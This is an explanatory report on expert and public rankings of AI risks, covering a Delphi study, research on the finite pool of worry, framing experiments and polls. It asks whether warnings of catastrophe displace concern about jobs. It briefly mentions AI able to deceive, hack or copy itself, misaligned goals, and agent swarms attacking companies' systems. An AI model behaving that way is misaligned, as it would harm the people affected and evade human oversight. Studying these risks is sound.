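The domains divide into the 24 narrower risks that the experts rated, none of which is called "extinction" or "unemployment". An AI catastrophe could fall under dangerous capabilities (AI that can deceive, hack, design weapons or copy itself), weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack others), or misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones). Economic harms are also split three ways, into power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and the devaluation of human effort. The first two overlap, because the definition of power centralisation includes growing inequality.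 Dividing one worry into three can push it down a list when people may choose only a few items, and this could have happened here to either catastrophe or economic harms.

### How the study worked

The Delphi method collects expert judgement where there is little data. Experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who the others are. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and anyone can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and repetition clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a question. However, people may drift towards the majority just because it is the majority.

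Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Some changed their minds, including one who raised their rating of schools' vulnerability from "minimal" to "high" after reading what others had written about networks of AI agents. Another refused to change their answer, and wrote that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud was like holding judges responsible for crime.

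To join the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's staff sat on the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

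For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity for the years 2025 to 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
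| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any of them reached.

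The severity score is an average of the levels, weighted by the points. An expert who gave 20 points to catastrophic, 30 to severe, 35 to substantial, 10 to minor and 5 to negligible would produce:

(5 × 0.20) + (4 × 0.30) + (3 × 0.35) + (2 × 0.10) + (1 × 0.05) = 3.5

Experts answered questions about two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, but they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

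### The results

With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These four had the highest severity scores:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
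| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

The intervals for dangerous capabilities and power centralisation mostly overlap, so the study can't establish which is more likely to end in catastrophe. In addition, some people rated only one of the two risks.

False information ranked fifth in severity, with a score of 3.44 but only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Its severity score nearly matches that of dangerous capabilities because experts put more of their points on the levels just below the top. A reader who cares mostly about the worst outcomes would rank it much lower than fifth.

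The gap between dangerous AI and economic harm narrowed when experts assumed mitigations. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and by 7 for power centralisation. Inequality and unemployment stayed at 11%, level with power centralisation, and environmental harm stayed at 12%, though only 34 experts rated it. One reason may be how experts interpreted "mitigations". An expert who kept a high figure for power centralisation explained that "pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition", and that antitrust cases are slow. Someone who had imagined the break-up of large technology companies might have given a lower figure.

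Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competitive dynamics, a race between companies or countries to release AI first, is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race can lead a company to release a dangerous model, and any resulting disaster then counts towards both risks. Governance failure overlaps with other risks in the same way. One expert gave it a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases.

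MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the percentages together. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if the risks are mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, the overall chance could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, though logically it can't be lower.

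The researchers also asked everyone, whatever their field, to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality tied for fourth at 21.6%. If people had picked three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%. The top choices got roughly twice that, but none came close to a majority. Power centralisation ranks high both when specialists score its severity and when the whole panel picks its main concerns, which is better evidence of real concern than either result alone.

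### What counted as catastrophic

The dollar threshold for the top level is far easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of annual US output, and a single bad hurricane can cost as much. Yet the scale labeled that figure "economic collapse to global economic collapse", so experts had to decide whether to go by the label or the number.

One expert who applied the study's numerical threshold pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, and the study would class this as catastrophic even if the world was otherwise flourishing. One extra percentage point of US unemployment for a year would also qualify, since 1.7 million people losing $70,000 each comes to $119 billion. Economists expect rapid AI progress to add about one point by 2030.

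Losses can also build up slowly. Some experts divided the $100 billion threshold by the five years of the forecast and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold. One of them wrote that AI financial scams had already exceeded that amount. The researchers had originally set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. The change left a gap in the scale, and an expert asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

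Because the threshold is this low, slow economic harms can reach the top level without killing anyone, which helps them rank higher. The top level also groups together catastrophes of very different severity. At the official US value of a life, a million deaths is a loss about 140 times as large as $100 billion. The 18% for power centralisation could refer to either loss, or to something worse, because permanent authoritarian rule is on the same level.

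Still, if everyone had gone by the dollar figure, inequality and unemployment would probably have scored well above 11%. Many experts must have pictured something closer to a collapse, or expected mitigation to work well. The averages also combine answers from experts who read the scale differently. The mean is 20% if every expert says 20%, but also if a fifth of them think the harm has already happened and the rest rule it out. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how much weight to give catastrophic outcomes.

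Journalists drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and gave the full definition further down. The experts did not separately estimate the chance of a million deaths, which must be lower than one in five unless every catastrophe they imagined was that deadly. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* cited the same study to argue that the debate has focused too much on "science-fiction scenarios" while structural harms accumulate. That argument holds only if one ignores the two risks on the list with the highest chance of catastrophe.

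Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider a 10% risk of catastrophe intolerable. That is surely true of a catastrophe that kills a million people, but the comparison is weaker for a $100 billion loss spread over five years and many countries, because societies accept losses that large from many ordinary activities, including driving.

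### How experts weighed probability against magnitude

Some panelists explained in written comments how they reached their numbers. Saeri and colleagues published three to five of these comments for most risks and chose them partly to show different lines of reasoning, so readers can't use them to judge how common each view was.

One expert deliberately passed over very likely harms that laws and technical safeguards will probably contain, such as leaks of private data. The expert instead chose harms that would be hard to reverse, including dangerous capabilities, which they described as "low-probability but high-impact". In effect, the expert was judging tractability, since a likely harm ranks lower if somebody is going to fix it anyway.

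Another expert made the opposite choice, picking biased decisions, AI-driven scams, and misinformation that erodes trust and consensus, because these harms are already happening in courts, hospitals and elections and "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". The comment resembles those made by critics of extinction talk. Like the columnists' arguments, it shows that the harms are likely but not how large they are.

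The most extreme trade-off between probability and severity concerned the welfare of AI systems, or the possibility that they could suffer. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounts to nothing, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming to date. A strict calculation of expected loss might rank this risk first. The scale could not rate it because the ten kinds of harm covered only people, property and nature, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their charts.

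Experts who commented on misalignment disagreed about how the risk was spread across levels of severity, as well as how large it was. Some thought of a single superintelligent system that would turn out either safe or disastrous, which puts most of the points at the two ends of the scale. One instead expected a growing number of narrow AI agents, each pursuing a limited goal such as profit or user engagement and causing moderate damage. That view moves points from both ends to the middle. Two people can therefore report similar average severity while one fears a rare disaster and the other fears frequent accidents.

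Experts sometimes had different scenarios in mind when they rated power centralisation. One expert imagined large AI companies squeezing out start-ups, with losses to investors of $100 million to $10 billion, and rated that as severe. Another described three companies that hold most people's data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. The first scenario is ordinary business competition, while the second could lead to the loss of popular control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The 18% average includes both kinds of answer.

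One expert feared a "slow burn" of mass job displacement in which tax receipts fall, governments run huge deficits and people riot. This would plainly be catastrophic, while a million engineers losing a year's pay might not be. But several steps would all have to happen within five years, so an expert picturing this scenario would give a lower probability than one counting lost wages.

### Why the probabilities are so high

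The Delphi panel's estimates are well above those of most forecasters, though different thresholds make them hard to compare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%. That would mean about 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was one million. The institute's lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is closer to the panel's, and its experts' answers imply roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone higher than that, even though its threshold required far more deaths.

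Part of the difference is that the Delphi study also counted gradual losses and damage to rights, privacy and democracy. Saeri and colleagues add that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it.

The choice of experts probably explains some of the rest. People who study AI risk professionally and volunteer for a survey about it may worry more than their colleagues do. They also rated only their own fields, and few people specialise in a danger they think is trivial. This could inflate all 24 figures without changing their order much. It would distort the order only if some fields attract more worried people than others, which is possible, but the study can't show whether they do. The researchers chose specialists because few general forecasters know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart,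 and they describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

The relative positions are therefore more useful than the percentages for the dispute over priorities. The study also leaves out what could be done about each risk and at what cost.

### Other rankings

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The report is meant to summarise scientific evidence, so it sorts risks by type without giving each a probability. An Australian government summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, lists the three types as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include harm to the labour market.

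The International AI Safety Report 2026 is about equally cautious in its findings on the two sides of the dispute. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, and the effects on jobs have so far been mixed. The report doesn't give a single order of priority, and the evidence it summarises predates the events of September.

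The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI among global risks of every kind, from war to pollution. In its survey of more than 1,300 people on the leading risks for 2026, 7% chose misinformation and disinformation, 4% chose "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which ranked eighth, and 3% chose inequality, which ranked tenth.

The ranking depends heavily on the period experts are asked about. When the World Economic Forum asked how severe each risk would be, inequality ranked seventh over both two years and ten. AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, which the Forum says was the largest rise of any risk on the list. Respondents therefore saw inequality as the worse problem in the short term but AI as worse later. The Delphi study asked about five years and found power centralisation and dangerous AI almost level. That result falls between the Forum's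 two, but this may be a coincidence, since the questions and the people were so different.

Neither of the World Economic Forum's categories matches one side of the AI debate. "Inequality" includes inequality from any cause, and most causes have nothing to do with AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI" covers lost jobs as well as threats to global security, so a respondent who expected mass unemployment and one who expected a war between machines could both have ranked it higher. The forum also found that respondents saw inequality as the risk most connected to the others over the next decade. If they are right, inequality's rank understates its importance, because some of the harm it causes is counted under other risks.

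## Whether talk of catastrophe displaces public concern about other harms

In three experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about an AI catastrophe made readers take catastrophe more seriously but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. These experiments are the most direct test so far of the premise that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to economic harms. However, they measured worry, while critics such as Mollick complain about what gets people's attention. Research on climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that worry and attention can change independently.

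### The finite pool of worry

The premise resembles an older idea in psychology, the "finite pool of worry". According to the Association for Psychological Science, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term in 1991 to describe how people worry less about one risk as they worry more about another. Suppose a woman is worried about losing her job and about her mother's health, and then starts to fear that AI will kill everyone. If her total worry is fixed, she will worry less about her job, her mother's health, or both. If it can grow, she can fear AI and still worry as much as before about her job.

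*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) advised caution in raising concern about global warming because people might become less concerned about other risks. The pandemic later let researchers test whether a new worry displaces existing ones, because it caused enormous worry within weeks for reasons unrelated to the climate.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. Their answers did not change significantly on three of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was. On the fourth, ratings of the threat to "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% said climate change was a bigger future threat to the world than Covid, and 33% said the opposite.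 Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

Climate protests and wildfires between the two surveys might have raised concern about climate change and hidden a fall caused by Covid. Evensen and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt it, since the pandemic affected people's lives far more directly. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as Covid took up more of people's attention and worry in the US, Italy and China, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

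The fall in attention was even larger on American Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that climate change featured in 0.25% of the links people shared on a typical day before March 24, 2020, and in 0.05% over the following months. The number of climate links also fell, so their share did not shrink just because people posted more about Covid. Sharing recovered for a while that autumn, when wildfires set records in the western states.

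Some evidence supports the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change when Covid cases and deaths were higher. Their data covered nearly 19 million tweets, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). But the most anxious people may have switched to tweeting about Covid, which would leave calmer people tweeting about the climate even if nobody had become less worried about it. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that the link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years, so any displacement may fade as people get used to a new threat.

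Experiments on the same question have also produced conflicting results. In one described by Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Europeans were less supportive of climate policies after a message that mentioned Covid or Russian military aggression than after one about climate alone. In another, the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

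Whether a new subject displaces an older one seems to depend on how closely the two are related. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, followed users of the social network Bluesky before and after war broke out between Iran, the US and Israel on February 28, 2026. Nearly half of the users whose reposts about conflicts had mostly been about Russia and Ukraine switched to reposting mostly about the new war. Users who had focused on Israel and Palestine were more likely to keep reposting about that conflict, often alongside the new one. The shares of posts on other political subjects and on non-political subjects both fell. Kalashi and colleagues also point out that in the study by Sisco and colleagues, people who gave more attention to Covid gave less to terrorism but more to unemployment and other economic problems, which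 the pandemic was making worse.

Extinction and job loss through AI look more like related subjects than rival ones. They involve the same companies and technology, and journalists often ask about both in one interview, as in one where Mollick complained about doomsday talk and then discussed jobs. If the pattern on Bluesky holds for AI, alarm about extinction would take attention mainly from subjects unrelated to AI.

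Lockdowns upended nearly everyone's life but barely reduced worry about the climate, so it would be surprising if some frightening posts by AI researchers stopped people worrying about work. The comparison is imperfect, however. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had by then become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. The fear of losing a job to AI is newer and may be easier to displace.

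### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the premise on AI itself in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The first, on February 1, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans.

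Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality or sensationalism.

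Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined several things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

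The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines on the average rating.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
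| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass that test by chance even if none were true.

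Six of the table's seven effects on concern about immediate harm are positive, and the only statistically clear one is an increase. If catastrophe headlines distracted people from immediate harm, these effects should be negative. Reading about extinction may have made people warier of AI in general.

The exception is a 0.42-point fall, on a ten-point scale, in how significant people in the second experiment thought immediate harms would be. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment, which was larger, did not repeat the result. Its published figures give a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Weighting the two experiments equally gives an average fall of about 0.16 points, and the data can't rule out a distraction effect that small.

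People were more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. Whichever headlines they saw, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential harm could mean the end of humanity. The rating scale stopped at ten, which left little room to distinguish a very bad outcome from a far worse one, so these ratings are a poor guide to how people weigh the size of a harm.

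Hoes does not seem to have been fond of talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the post in which she announced the paper and contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she cautiously concludes that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to the harm AI is doing now.

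### What five headlines cannot test

Participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, whereas critics worry about months of coverage, which could have effects that a few minutes of reading does not. The control group had also lived through the 2023 extinction statement and the news that followed, so the experiments measured the effect of more warnings of catastrophe on people who had probably heard some already. AI systems were also much weaker in early 2024 than they are now. Nobody had yet seen a swarm of agents attack other companies' computers, or three Anthropic researchers warn within a day or so that AI could kill everyone.

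Longer exposure can change what people think about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, followed by about 50 minutes of discussion and questions. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 33% raised their estimate of the risk and 7% lowered it. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, Soares co-wrote the study, and the surveys did not ask about jobs. Asking about jobs before and after a similar event would be a useful test of whether talk of extinction distracts people from that concern.

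The bigger limitation is that the experiments measured worry rather than attention. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate immediate harms, and people could raise one rating without lowering another. In ordinary life, someone who spends the evening reading about extinction has less time to read about layoffs. The pandemic studies found displacement mainly in what people posted and shared, which the ratings in these experiments could not have detected. Researchers could come closer to measuring attention by asking an open question, such as what concerns people most about AI, or by letting people choose which of several articles to read next.

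The effects in the table are also for immediate harms as a group, which included bias and misinformation as well as job loss. A rise in concern about misinformation could in principle offset a fall in concern about jobs. The findings are also about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts them as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim but notes that they do not show what happens to funding and regulation.

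### Which warnings move people to act

If extinction concerned the public more than any other harm, warnings about it should do well when people choose between warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

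This method forces people to choose, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Jobs ranked first of the six themes and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last among most groups of people. It did best among those aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a firm called Blue State, and their paper sets out how to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They count extinction among the risks of AI, and hope that public concern about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release, that also make a catastrophe less likely. Their result is more believable because it went against the theme that many of their allies care about most, but it also supports the campaign strategy they recommend.

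The scores are relative, so the theme in last place might still move many people. They also depend on the wording of just three messages per theme. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

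The main difficulty for the distraction claim is that a message can hold people's attention without moving them to act. Many people would click on a headline about the end of the world and then forget it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to September 2025, even after the 2023 statement, which suggests that few people were looking for the subject. They also found that searches for "AI suicide" far exceeded those for "AI extinction" in August 2025, after news of a teenager's death. These figures predate the warnings of September 2026.

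AI as a whole also took up little of the public's concern. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People could therefore worry much more about AI without having to worry less about any one of its risks.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Polls after the September warnings found that many Americans were concerned about humanity's survival, but they did not find that people had stopped caring about other harms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in total, about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can be somewhat concerned about a possibility they think very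 unlikely, so the 73% does not measure how many people expect a catastrophe.

In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% would include anyone whose main fear is that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, so the figure doesn't show how many people care more about present harms than about catastrophe. The answers do suggest that the scenario in the Anthropic researchers' posts, in which AI itself kills everyone, had not displaced people's other fears about AI.

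The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the reverse, little changed since March. The first figure might have dropped if the September warnings had drawn concern away from ordinary harms. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because some respondents may have been thinking partly of extinction, and bad news about jobs might have offset any drop in concern.

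CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (updated September 18, 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also described Americans as concerned that AI may take jobs and optimistic about scientific advances. People can evidently hold all three views at once.

The longest comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

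The nearest equivalent for economic fears is Chapman University's yearly survey, which asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), published on October 20, reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, AI hurting the economy came seventh, and AI replacing people at work was in the top 25. Chapman collected its data in the spring, so these fears had grown before the September warnings, and the survey does not measure how they changed afterwards.

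Taken together, the polls suggest that worry about extinction and worry about the economy have both grown, at least in parts of the public. They do not establish that the two rose together, because they differ in wording, dates and how they report results. Establishing that would require asking similar samples the same questions about both worries at the same times.

Even accurate trends in public concern about jobs and extinction would not show what caused them. More capable AI gives people more reason to worry about both, so the two concerns could rise together even if each reduced the other. Suppose the share of people concerned about jobs rose from 50% to 60% as concern about extinction also rose, but would have reached 65% without talk of extinction. That talk would have displaced some concern about jobs, even though polls showed an increase. A fall in concern about jobs would also be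 hard to interpret, because good news about employment could explain it.

Comparing liberals with conservatives is a slightly better test. If worry about extinction displaces worry about jobs, concern about jobs should have grown more slowly since 2023 among liberals, whose fear of extinction rose by 19 points, than among conservatives. But the two groups read different news, work in different industries and have different views of the government in power, any of which could affect how much they worry about jobs.

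### How people treat rare dangers

A critic could drop the claim about displacement and argue that people give rare, vivid dangers more weight than they deserve. There is good evidence for this in some circumstances. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people weigh stated probabilities when choosing between gambles:

w(p) = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)^(1/k)

Here p is the true probability and w(p) is the weight a person gives it. If k is 1, the two are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated k at 0.69 for losses, so people treat a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 77%. A certain loss keeps its full weight. Someone who heard that AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90% chance of causing large job losses would then overrate the first danger and underrate the second, as critics fear.

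The formula comes from choices about money in which people knew the exact odds. When people have to learn the odds from experience, they tend to make the opposite mistake. Weber describes an experiment with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so both decks were worth $9 a card on average. The sure $9 was chosen by 72% of people who saw the odds on a chart, but by only 24% of those who had to learn them by turning over cards.

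One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare events. Someone who turns over five cards from the second deck, putting each one back, has a 59% chance of never seeing a zero. Another reason is that people give recent events more weight, and a rare event has usually not happened recently. Weber thinks this is why doctors, who have vaccinated thousands of children without trouble, worry less about side effects than parents who have just read the statistics.

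Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and most people use AI every day without anything terrible happening, so experience should make them underrate the danger. People have more experience of job loss from AI. In YouGov's summer 2026 survey, about 3% of American workers said they had lost a job to AI. If those losses were spread evenly, someone who knew 50 workers would have a 78% chance of knowing at least one of them. Weber adds that people give a rare event too much weight just after it occurs, so an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could push them from too little concern to too much.

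People's concern about a hazard depends on their feelings as well as the odds. Psychologists use "dread" for the gut fear that some hazards provoke, often because they seem uncontrollable or could kill many people at once. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people see the coronavirus and climate change, found that dread and the sense of threat were so closely related that they formed a single dimension. People who perceived more threat were also more willing to support government spending on research to reduce it. Wording can also change how much a hazard frightens people. Weber cites research in which reports of "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used the disease's scientific name. Similarly, "AI could kill us all" is probably more frightening than "existential risk".

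People need to picture a danger to dread it, and an AI takeover is hard to picture. Weber argues that distant, abstract and statistical dangers fail to alarm people even when analysis gives them reason to be alarmed. Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death also make people defensive and lead them to dismiss the message. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI, though it would fit the low scores that their messages about existential risk received.

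When a danger arouses strong feelings, people may stop considering how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The odds made much more difference when the threat was a $20 fine, for which the amounts were $1 and $18.

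Critics can fairly cite this as a reason people might panic about a minute risk of extinction. But people who ignore the odds will also react too weakly when a risk is large. Someone who feels the same alarm at a 0.01% chance of catastrophe as at a 10% chance cannot be reacting correctly to both. In the earlier comparison with lost jobs, the deaths of a tenth of the population became the larger expected loss at a probability of about 0.4%. The same amount of public fear could be excessive if the true probability is well below that and inadequate if it is the 5% that the median expert gave for rapid progress, and the vividness of the scenario does not help people tell which is true.

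## Whether it displaces laws, money and research on other harms

People can worry about extinction and unemployment at the same time, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest. But legislatures have limited time to debate bills and foundations have limited budgets, so talk of catastrophe could crowd out work on other harms in these institutions even if it doesn't change public opinion. US federal documents, California's main law on advanced AI and the leading companies' safety policies all give far more space to weapons and cyberattacks than to wages or monopoly, but it is much less clear that talk of catastrophe is the reason.

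### The visibility gap

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and speculative risks. They argue that by 2023 researchers had documented discrimination, privacy violations, exploited labour and heavy use of natural resources. Yet the most prominent international initiatives of that year, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, concentrated on technical safety and global catastrophe. They think the extinction statement of May 2023 helped narrow the agenda.

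To fill the gap, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories. The review shows that researchers had written a great deal about present harms, but it doesn't measure how much time the summit or the G7 gave to each subject. The summit's programme gives them some support, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and mass automation. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if those bodies and governments then address those harms.

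Concern about catastrophe displaces attention to jobs or monopoly only if that attention is lower than it would otherwise have been, and a gap alone does not establish this. Shares can mislead. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about jobs and discrimination. After a warning about extinction, it holds ten a year, six about jobs and discrimination and four about catastrophe. The share of hearings about ordinary harms falls from 100% to 60%, but their number rises from four to six.

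### What US federal documents cover

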